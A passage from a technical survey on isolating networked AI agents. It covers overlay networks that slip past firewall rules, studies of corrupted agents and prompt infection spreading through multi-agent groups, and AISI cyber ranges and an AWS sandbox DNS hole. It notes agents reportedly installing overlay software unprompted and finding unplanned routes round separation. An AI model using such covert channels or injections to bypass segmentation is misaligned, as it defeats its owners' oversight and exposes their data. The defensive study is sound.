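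Registry nodes check and publish what each agent offers, and discovery nodes suggest suitable agents. Above them, root nodes authorise registry operators and publish which credentials are no longer valid. Agents must be able to communicate without sending their traffic through any of these nodes, so the nodes cannot read it or cut it off. Two agents verify each other and connect directly or through their organisations' gateways.

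This limits the central operators' power, as intended, but it also makes blocking an agent indirect, because a revocation works only if the other agents and gateways check for it. The important component for the firm is its own gateway, which can apply local rules and remove private data from what it passes on. Xu and colleagues treat a discovery result as a recommendation, so finding the records agent in a directory doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

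*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) puts more of the control in the routers. Agents register the operations they offer with a router, and registrations expire unless renewed. Routers exchange lists of these operations with approved neighbours. When the planner requests an operation, its router checks the caller's identity and looks for the highest-priority rule that matches the caller, its *tenant* (the administrative group it belongs to) and the operation. If that rule denies the request, the router rejects it, even if lower-priority rules would allow it. If a router starts up with an invalid policy, it denies requests until someone repairs the policy file.

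Only after these checks does the router rank the remaining routes. Leaving aside a cap on very large values, the score is

*S* = *w*_L *L* + ⌊*C*/*d*⌋ + *w*_U *U* + *w*_T (100 − *T*) + *w*_H *H* + *P*

where *L* is the delay in milliseconds, *C* the cost, *U* the load in parts per thousand, *T* a trust score set by policy, *H* the number of routers on the way and *P* a penalty for less preferred neighbours. The weights *w* and the divisor *d* are settings, and the lowest score wins. Take two free routes with no penalty, a weight of 10 on trust and 1 on everything else. A route with 20 ms delay, a load of 300, trust of 90 and one router scores 20 + 300 + 100 + 1 = 421. A faster, less busy route with 5 ms delay, a load of 100, trust of 60 and two routers scores 5 + 100 + 400 + 2 = 507 and loses.

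For isolation, the order of the two stages matters more than the formula, because a route that the rules exclude stays excluded whatever its score. The formula still matters if an approved router falsely advertises low delay and load to attract requests, since a high weight on trust gives some protection against that. For agents behind NAT, the router keeps an outgoing connection to a relay, and Nexilume notes that this does not itself hide messages from the relay's operator.

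| | Who assigns addresses | Who can see what | Who can block an agent | How groups stay apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACN | The agent, from its key | Relays see who communicates, and delegated peers may read messages | Individual peers, but nobody for the whole network | Separate networks, or peers with access lists |
| Pilot | The registry | The registry sees trust pairs, and an observer can tell which daemons communicate | The other agent by revoking trust, or a network's administrator by expelling it | Numbered networks and pairwise trust |
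| AXL | The agent, from its key | Applications can list who else is on the network | Gensyn describes no method | Separate networks |
| CAICT draft | Registry nodes assign or verify identifiers | Directories see what agents offer, not their messages | Root nodes publish revocations, which others must apply | Each organisation's gateway and rules |
| Nexus | Agents register with a router, and the local network supplies any public address | Routers see requests, and relays may see messages | Router operators, by rule | Tenant rules and approved neighbours |

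Pilot supports up to 65,534 separate networks, far fewer than VXLAN's 16.8 million but enough for most companies. The more serious limit is that its network boundaries depend on one registry's membership list, while a cloud provider enforces its boundaries on every packet, outside the customer's machines.

### What the developers have measured

All the available figures come from the developers themselves. Rahmani and colleagues tested networks of 2 to 256 peers on a single computer, repeating each measurement at least 20 times. They left out the steps that sign and check which peer represents an agent. Looking up an agent took these times on average:

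| Peers | Lookup time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 4.05 |
| 256 | 12.27 |

These lookup times are negligible for agents, but they grew faster than the network did. Between 32 and 256 peers, the network grew eightfold and the lookup time grew 27-fold, although Rahmani and colleagues describe the trend as linear instead of logarithmic. This is probably because 256 peers were competing for one computer's processors, which would not happen on the internet, where network delays would matter more. The test therefore shows that the software works but not how it would perform at scale. The developers also report several thousand agents in regular use but give no measurements from them.

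For Pilot, Calin lists 983 software tests and trials in five Google Cloud regions, including some with symmetric NAT. He also studied the live network in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), using a snapshot of the registry from 11 February 2026, when it held 626 agents. He could not read their messages, so he analysed which agents trusted which. Of 195,625 possible pairs, 1,567 (0.8%) trusted each other, and agents had about five partners on average.

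That supports the claim that pairwise trust is narrow, but only for direct contact. The largest connected group contained 412 agents, which form 84,666 pairs (412 × 411 ÷ 2). If every agent forwarded everything it received, at least 43% of all pairs in the network could exchange text, 54 times the share that trusted each other directly. Real agents don't forward everything, so this is a worst case, which matters mainly if agents may be cooperating.

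Calin goes further and concludes that the agents formed something like a society without human design. Trust links clustered 47 times more than in a random network of the same size, and agents often trusted others that had registered at about the same time. He writes that most of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found and installed Pilot on their own. The registry data can't confirm this because it records which links exist but not who decided to create them. About 64% of the agents had a trust relationship with themselves, which Calin says may have come from setup scripts that work through a list of addresses. Such scripts could also have created the links between neighbouring addresses, and therefore some of the clustering.

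All 626 agents were on the backbone, with no separate networks in use, so the study provides no evidence on how well Pilot keeps groups apart. No independent study of the network seems to exist yet.

Nexilume's evaluation of Nexus is broader, but its main results concern computing capacity and control of devices. In one test, a calculation arrived every second and had to finish within two seconds. The cloud service needed two processors when it did all the work, but only a quarter of a processor when machines outside the cloud helped. This eightfold reduction counts only cloud processors, not the outside machines that did the rest of the work. Nexus completed all 24 model-driven tasks and the workflow system Dify completed 22, a difference too small to rank them. Dapr, an established tool for calls between services, answered faster than Nexus but needed more memory.

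In the test most relevant to isolation, Nexilume let an agent read a file, revoked the agent's permission and checked whether its next write went through. The system blocked the write in all six cases. This is a good sign, but a mechanism that failed a quarter of the time would still pass six tests in a row about 18% of the time. The cloud service in these experiments ran on one 14-core machine and the router was a virtual machine, so the results may not carry over to the varied routers in homes and offices.

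### The conflict with firewalls

Supporters of pairwise trust compare it with a virtual private network (VPN), which often gives a remote machine access to a whole office network. If an intruder takes over the coder agent on the developer's laptop, such a VPN may expose every server in the office. With Pilot, the intruder can contact only the planner, and the agents' locations stay hidden from everyone else. For agents that belong to different companies, this improves on giving each agent a public web address or opening a company network to outsiders.

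Operators of the underlying network object that agents can use an overlay to get around firewall rules. Suppose the web reader and the records agent are in separate segments, with rules that block all traffic between them but allow connections to the internet. If both agents join an overlay, they can exchange messages through its relay without anyone changing a rule. None of these messages pass through the firewall between the segments. They do pass through the firewall at the edge, but only as encrypted packets going to an outside address, which don't reveal which agent they are for or what they request.

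Agents may be able to join an overlay without anyone's help. AXL runs without administrator rights, so an agent that can download and start a program could join from an ordinary account. If Calin is right that OpenClaw agents installed Pilot unprompted, some owners already have overlay software on their machines that they didn't choose. In Amazon's cloud, a new security group would allow the connection by default.

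One response is to manage who belongs to the overlay. A company can use its own private network within Pilot, link agents to its existing staff directory, expel members and log every change in trust. Nexus and the CAICT draft offer similar control through approved routers and registries. These controls give the owner a record that an ordinary firewall wouldn't have, and they work well for agents that stay in the managed overlay, but they do nothing about an agent that also joins a different one.

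Another approach is to enforce policy at the overlay's endpoints, where the traffic is no longer encrypted. A gateway there can check which agent is calling and what it is requesting. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a white paper unrelated to ACN despite the shared initials, proposes that agents disclose selected facts to the network, such as their identity, authority and type of task, while keeping the content private. A firewall could then apply rules to traffic it can't read, as long as someone other than the agent vouches for those facts.

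Whether this holds depends on where the endpoint runs. Pilot's daemon runs on the agent's machine and accepts commands from any program that can open its local connection. Calin's specification recommends running the daemon under a separate user account, but an agent with administrator rights could get around that, just as it could switch off a local firewall. A gateway on another machine that the owner controls is much safer.

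The strongest defense is to deny outgoing traffic by default in the network beneath the overlay. An agent that can't reach a registry, relay or peer can't join, no matter what software it has installed. The owner can then allow connections to a single relay or gateway that the company runs. Traffic will be somewhat slower without the direct paths that hole punching provides, and the company has to keep the relay running. But the owner can block any message between segments there, even if its content is encrypted. That control is probably worth the delay for agents that handle customer data.

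Developers' laptops are harder to control, because the company doesn't control the home router or the café's wireless network. It can route the laptop's traffic through the office, or run the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the company's gateway. Even then, if the allowlist includes a large public service where anyone can host a relay, the agents can build an overlay through that service.

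## Experiments on how communication structure spreads errors and attacks

Blocking a path between two agents is worthwhile only if it reduces the damage a corrupted agent can do. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether it does, using small groups of agents. They decide which agents may exchange messages, corrupt one of them and measure the effect on the rest.

### How the experiments work

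Most of the experiments compare the same few structures. In a chain, each agent communicates only with its immediate neighbours. In a star, every agent communicates with a central hub, as the firm's four workers do with the planner. A tree branches from a root. In a full mesh, or complete graph, every agent communicates with every other. Connecting six agents takes 5 two-way links in a chain, star or tree, and 15 in a full mesh.

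Researchers usually corrupt an agent by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. They might instruct it to defend a wrong answer against all objections. In other experiments, they plant false records in an agent's memory, put malicious text in a tool's output or insert mistakes into messages. In the simplest tests, each agent answers a question alone, then reads its neighbours' answers and revises its own, often over several rounds.

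Studies usually measure spread by the attack success rate, but they define it differently. It can be the share of all agents that give wrong answers, the share that change from right to wrong, or the share of harmful tasks the group completes. A rate of 30% in one study therefore can't be compared with 30% in another. Some studies also measure how well agents in each structure do ordinary work without an attack.

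### The experiments of 2024

*Agent Smith* (2024) claims in its subtitle that a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast", that is, get them past their safety training. The agents passed the harmful image to one another. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) used a malicious text prompt that copied itself from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

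Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, compared structures directly. They used six copies of GPT-4o mini, one of which spread false information for ten rounds. The table gives the average accuracy of the other five, in percent:

| Structure | Facts, at the start | Facts, after ten rounds | Maths, at the start | Maths, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
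| Cycle (a closed chain) | 93.9 | 78.2 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 | 66.8 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Mesh | 94.1 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected groups are more vulnerable, but their figures don't support this very well, since the mesh has the most links and came second on facts and first on maths. The attacker's position is probably a better explanation. The paper's centrality values, which measure how well connected the attacker is, match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. They also imply that the "star" had ten links instead of five, with the outer agents joined in a ring, because the hub of such a network has a centrality of 0.544, exactly the value reported. The chain therefore had both fewer links than the star and a less well-connected attacker, so the experiment can't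 separate the two effects.

False factual claims spread much further than mathematical errors, perhaps because agents can check calculations themselves. Biased statements hardly spread at all. In a test with harmful content, one normal agent placed among five corrupted ones was almost unaffected.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found a different ranking. Faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper attributes the smaller loss in hierarchical teams to the higher-level agent, which sees several agents' answers to the same subtask and can notice when one is wrong.

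### When spread becomes exponential

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when spread becomes exponential. Suppose that a corrupted agent sends a bad instruction to all its contacts, and that each contact adopts it with probability 0.2. An agent with 9 contacts corrupts 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 others on average, and one with 3 contacts corrupts 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If each newly corrupted agent does the same, the average number of new cases at each step is:

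| Step | 9 contacts each | 3 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 0.08 |

If each affected agent passes the problem to more than 1 other on average, each step produces more new cases than the last. Below 1, the outbreak dies out. With 3 contacts, the first agent leads to only 1.5 further cases on average, however large the group. Cutting the contacts from 9 to 6 would slow the spread but not stop it, because 6 × 0.2 is 1.2, which is still above 1.

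The sum counts every contact as new. In a mesh of ten agents, all the agents have the same contacts, so there are soon no agents left to corrupt. The sum also treats all agents alike, although a hub has far more contacts than a leaf (an outer agent linked only to the hub), and it leaves out honest neighbours who might correct an agent's error.

A limit on links can still fail if agents keep exchanging messages over the links that remain, because repeated contact makes each agent more likely to adopt the instruction. If the chance of 0.2 applies to each round of messages, each contact has a 36% chance of having adopted the instruction after two rounds. Three contacts then give 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 expected adoptions, just above the threshold.

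In a group as small as the five-agent firm, the threshold matters less than which agent the instruction reaches. If the web reader corrupts only the records agent, the attack has barely spread, but the customer data may still be lost.

### Cutting links after detecting an attack

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with NetSafe's, leaves all links in place until an agent looks suspicious. After each round, the software feeds the agents' messages and the graph of who messaged whom into a graph neural network, which estimates how likely each agent is to be corrupted, based partly on its neighbours. The software then removes the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but not send them.

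They tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. When the attackers argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions, these percentages of agents gave wrong or malicious answers, averaged here over the five models:

| Structure | At the start | After three rounds | After three rounds, with links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 25.7 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Tree | 27.0 | 48.4 | 30.8 |
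| Star | 28.0 | 55.3 | 30.3 |
| Random links | 25.1 | 53.9 | 29.4 |

Cutting links stopped most of the spread in every structure. Wang and colleagues trained the method on groups of eight agents, but it also worked in larger groups. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of agents corrupted after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%.

When the attack came through a tool's output, groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the defence than without it in all four structures. In the star, for example, the attack rate rose from 16.7% to 25%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only limit an attack that has already succeeded, because it needs corrupted messages to detect. If an agent leaks the customer database in its first message, cutting its links afterwards does not undo the leak.

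False alarms are another risk, especially in a star. *BlindGuard* (2025), which describes another detector for groups of agents, reports a case where the detector flagged an innocent hub. If the firm's software made this mistake and cut the planner's outgoing links, the workers would receive no more jobs.

### The hub and the leaves

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, varied the attacker's position while keeping the communication structure fixed. They ran groups of four, six or eight agents on six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. One agent argued for a wrong answer for ten rounds. It had to persuade the others because it could not inject instructions into them. The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the group got right without an attacker.

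To explain the results, the paper borrows the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, which describes how people in a group change their opinions. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b* as follows:

*b*ᵢ(t+1) = γ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γ)α*b*ᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(t)

Here *s* is the agent's original belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, α is its attachment to its current belief, and *w* is the weight it gives each neighbour. Suppose an agent starts out 80% sure of the right answer while its neighbours average 20%. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, one round of messages lowers its belief to 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.56.

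Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation, which the agents don't calculate themselves, to the beliefs that agents reported. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and task. It was somewhat less accurate at predicting the last three rounds from the earlier ones.

The equation also gives the attacker's share of the group's final opinion. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas using the invented values above, assuming each agent gives equal attention to every neighbour. The last column is the success rate measured in the paper.

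| Attacker's position | Share among 6 agents | Share among 100 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Anywhere in a mesh | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The calculated and measured columns describe different quantities, so only their rankings can be compared. The column for 100 agents shows that adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence when the others also receive messages from honest agents, but not when the attacker is the hub of a star, because the leaves receive messages only from the hub. In the experiments, larger groups were also generally safer, though extra agents could not make up for a corrupted hub.

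This result is encouraging for the firm as long as the planner is sound, because the agents most exposed to strangers, the web reader and the mail agent, are leaves. But a planner that reads web pages itself would have both the greatest exposure and the most dangerous position.

### When the attacker is the user

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested a different threat, in which every agent works as designed and the user asks for something harmful. They gave the same requests to a single agent and to groups of four specialists in a star, chain or mesh. Unlike most of the other studies, they also measured ordinary work. These are their results for GPT-4o, in percent of tasks completed:

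| Structure | Browser: harmful | Browser: ordinary | Code: harmful | Code: ordinary | Desktop: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 | 13.6 |

In the browser tests, the star's hub split each request into small steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form. Each specialist saw only its own steps, so it had little reason to refuse. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole request, and the group refused 78% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% in the star. In the coding tests, the chain ran through design, coding, review and testing. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

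The differences on the desktop tasks are too small to rank the structures, since the star completed four of the 44 harmful tasks and the chain completed seven. The browser and coding results are clearer, but they depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any configuration and none of the coding tasks, so structure may matter less as safety training improves. Hagag and colleagues did not test prompt injection or corrupted agents, and left out monitors and other dedicated safeguards.

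Their results still matter for network isolation, because rules that keep agents apart also limit what each agent knows. If the coder never sees why the planner wants a program, it cannot object to the purpose. The firm could let the planner include the user's original request with each job without adding a network path.

### What fewer links cost

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes a trade-off in which dense connections spread errors quickly and sparse ones make it harder for a group to correct them. Yu and colleagues saw a little of this correction in their maths test, where the mesh's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6% in the first two rounds despite the attacker, while the chain's fell from 86.6% to 86.0%. The mesh lost its gain over the following rounds.

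*MESA* reports a much larger benefit from extra links. In a customer-service task, each agent held different facts, so one corrupted channel could mislead the supervisor. Attacks on individual channels succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain but 10% in a mesh, where an agent could hear the same fact from more than one source. In a debate task, where every agent knew the question, attacks succeeded only 7% of the time on average.

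Hagag and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, and this did not consistently rise or fall with the number of links. In the browser tests, the star completed 41 of 42 tasks, while the mesh, which has more links, completed only 34. When the agents in the mesh could also see everyone's full history, they completed 41, and harmful completions rose only from 7 to 8 in 100. In the coding tests, the star completed 24 of 50 tasks and the mesh 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

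These figures suggest that a star network need not get less work done, but they don't measure speed. The studies mainly measure correct answers and completed tasks, so they provide little evidence about the overhead of sending every message between workers through the hub.

A star mainly loses a second opinion, which the firm can restore without linking the workers. It could add a second web reader that checks prices independently and reports only to the planner. This would add only two paths, one in each direction between the new reader and the planner, instead of the many in a mesh. The resulting structure would also be similar to the hierarchical arrangement that lost the least accuracy to faulty agents.

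### Keeping a link but trusting it less

Abedini and colleagues also tried trust scores as an alternative to fully opening or closing links. A central operator scores each agent by testing it on ten questions with known answers. The other agents see these scores beside each message and are told to give more weight to trusted senders. Against an ordinary attacker, the scores cut the attack success rate for GPT-5 mini from 0.19 to 0.02.

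An attacker that answered the test questions correctly and then began lying succeeded 83% of the time, far more often than with no defence. Random checks after the test reduced this to 35%, still above the original 19%. Severing a link avoids this weakness because an agent cannot regain the link by behaving well for a while.

Telling agents to be more stubborn also helped against most attackers, but Abedini and colleagues warn that a group of stubborn agents may fail to agree even when nobody is attacking. *AgentSafe* (2025) keeps the links between agents and manages data by security level. It reports better protection in chains, cycles, trees and meshes of 4 to 10 agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways to inject instructions into a six-agent system and found that four architectural defences together cut their success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

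### Why the studies disagree about central control

The rankings look contradictory until one compares who was corrupted and what the researchers counted:

| Study | What went wrong | What counted | Safest | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, facts | One agent lied, from the hub in the star | Average accuracy of the other agents | Chain | Star |
| *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Agents made errors | Accuracy of the team | Hierarchy | Linear |
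| Abedini and colleagues | One agent argued for a wrong answer | Honest agents that changed their minds | Star, attacker at a leaf | Star, attacker at the hub |
| Hagag and colleagues, browser | The user asked for harm | Harmful tasks completed | Mesh | Star |
| Hagag and colleagues, code | The user asked for harm | Harmful tasks completed | Star | Chain |
| *MESA*, customer service | One channel carried false messages | Successful attacks | Mesh | Chain |

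The table leaves out the single agent, which was safer than any group in Hagag and colleagues' coding tests.

Chains look robust in some experiments and fragile in others mostly because the experiments use different measures. Yu and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the normal agents, including those far from the attacker, which stayed accurate. When a chain produces one piece of work, each agent builds on the previous one's output, so an early error can end up in the result no matter how many agents were right.

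In a star network, the outcome depends on what the hub does. A sound hub that compares several answers filters out errors, but a corrupted one reaches every agent. A hub that splits up a harmful request can contribute to harm without anyone corrupting it. Whether central control is safer therefore depends on these details. For a firm worried mainly about hostile web pages, Abedini and colleagues' leaf attacks are the closest match, although real injected instructions may work better than the arguments their attacker used.

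### Links in code and links on a network

All of these structures exist in the software that runs the agents. In NetSafe, the structure is a table of ones and zeros, and the program adds one agent's answer to another's next prompt only where the table has a one. Unlinked agents are therefore kept apart without a firewall that could fail to block a message.

The agents in these experiments also don't look for other routes. Abedini and colleagues explicitly rule this out by assuming an attacker that doesn't know the structure, cannot change it and may send messages only in its turn. Most of the agents answer set questions and have no reason to leave messages in a shared file store. The agents in the July 2026 incident did find another route.

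The measured benefits therefore assume perfect separation, which a shared, writable repository would break. A more realistic test would put each agent on its own machine, enforce the structure with real firewall rules and include ordinary shared services. Researchers could then count how often attacks spread along permitted paths and how often they spread along paths left open by accident.

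## Outside tests and audits of network boundaries

Security testers often work on a cyber range, a network they build to attack. A range is closer to a working network than the message tables in the experiments above, because its firewalls can contain mistakes and its attacker looks for routes that nobody planned. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published results from several ranges. It tests whether one model can break through a company's network, not whether separated agents can find each other. The results are still relevant to the five-agent firm because the attacking model starts with access to the network, as a captured coder would.

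### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves finding flaws, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, and the steps form nine milestones.

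In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI had initially reported 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

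With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so this is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, went further and nearly completed the 32 steps. It also reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on this range. That delay matters because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's safeguards.

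The range made the attack easier because AISI had arranged the flaws in a sequence, so a route to the database always existed. The network also had no defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network with a faulty router

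AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for the corporate, management and research departments. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture.

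The work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had done so. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the typical times and costs from Help Net Security:

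| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are stronger evidence than 3 out of 10. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. A separate test also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

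However, the models skipped one of the boundaries that Zero Energy was supposed to test. AISI had meant them to take over the company's outward-facing machines first. A mistake in the router's settings let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected internal services directly. The four-bit example in the section on proofs has the same gap if the edge switch doesn't check the sender's number. Header space analysis can find such a gap before an attack if the software has the router's actual settings.

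The mistake makes the result less impressive as a break-in from outside, but it is also a warning that segmentation is hard to set up. Specialists spent five months on a fairly small network, a government agency helped with the review, and one boundary was still open. A firm whose coding agent edits network rules every week has many more chances to make such a mistake, and probably has nobody reviewing its rules as closely.

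Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. Comparing the two sets of runs would give a first estimate of how much the outer boundary contributes.

The range also had other weaknesses that help an attacker. AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulated machines, and the systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards, which would make the same models refuse some requests from public users.

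### How much an extra barrier is worth

AISI has not reported results for the same network with and without internal barriers, so neither range directly measures the effect of segmentation. A rough calculation can still show how the value of a barrier changes as models improve.

Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and that failing one ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts then passes each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 0.963. This would give an average of about 18 completed steps, below the 22 that AISI measured, so the assumptions are only roughly right. If the company's internal firewalls add ten more steps of the same difficulty, the success rates change as follows:

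| Success with 32 steps | Success with 42 steps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21% |
| 60% | 51% |
| 95% | 93% |

The same ten steps stop nearly a third of the weaker model's successful attacks but only about 2% of the strongest model's. A firm that relies on making an attack longer therefore loses most of its protection as models become more reliable. Removing a route is better, because the attacker then has to find a flaw in the device that enforces the rule. The Astra models found routes that AISI had not planned, so a firm cannot assume that no such flaw exists.

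An attacker stuck at a barrier may also get past it by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off.

Barriers also slow an attacker down, but the delay helps only if someone is monitoring the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes. A security team that noticed the first refused connection could use those hours to cut off the machine, but Zero Energy had no such team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security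 team, or proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Haigh mainly advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and be able to isolate a compromised system while critical services keep running. To follow the last recommendation, the five-agent firm has to decide in advance what happens when it disconnects the planner. All eight permitted paths run through the planner, so disconnecting it to contain an attack would stop the firm's work unless it had a spare.

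### Name lookups in Amazon's code sandbox

Cloud code sandboxes have a smaller boundary, but outside researchers have found holes there too. Amazon's AgentCore, the hosting service described earlier, includes a Code Interpreter that runs programs for agents. Customers choose one of three network modes: public, which has full internet access; VPC, in which the customer sets the rules; or sandbox, which AWS originally advertised as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

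Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that the sandbox mode of AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter blocked ordinary connections but still let programs look up names on the public internet through a shared DNS service. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that an attacker could use these lookups to control a program inside the sandbox and to get data out.

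To carry out the attack, an attacker first had to run code inside the interpreter. This is easier with an agent than with most software, because a prompt injection in a web page or spreadsheet may be enough. To steal stored data, the attacker also needed the interpreter to have permission to read it. BeyondTrust found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit granted far more access than most programs need, including permission to read all of the account's S3 storage and every secret in its password store. A narrower role would have exposed much less.

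It took more than seven months to close the hole:

| Date | Event, according to BeyondTrust |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix, which it later withdraws |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS says that it will change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes the finding |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the hole |

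In the public statement that BeyondTrust quotes, AWS said its services were operating as expected. Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3, which reasonably explains allowing some lookups, but not allowing lookups of any public name or promising complete isolation. AWS rated the problem 7.5 on the industry's ten-point severity scale. BeyondTrust sells security products and benefits from the publicity, but AWS reproduced the finding before disputing what to call it.

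Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported a similar problem on 7 April 2026, after a disclosure process that began in November 2025. According to haitmg.pl, an engineer's blog that recounts this, AWS had already tightened sandbox mode by then, about a week before the date BeyondTrust gives. Both accounts describe the hole in sandbox mode as closed.

The engineer also tested the other modes and found that, on 26 April, VPC mode still allowed the same kind of leak unless the customer had added Amazon's separate filter for name lookups. AWS recommends VPC mode for complete isolation, so a customer who followed that advice without adding the filter could have moved from a mode that AWS had repaired to one with the same weakness. The engineer disclosed that he also wrote one of the audit tools mentioned in the post. He tested one service at one point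 in time, and AWS may have changed the default since.

Agents isolated from each other could also use unrestricted DNS lookups to exchange text through an outside server, much as they could through an overlay's relay. Logs of ordinary connections would not show that the agents were communicating.

### Audits that use AI models

A firm can also look for its own mistakes before an attacker does. AISI had several frontier models search for weaknesses in a staging copy of its cloud system, which had the same detection and defences as the real one. Every model found something worth fixing. AISI expects that the models would have found more with larger computing budgets.

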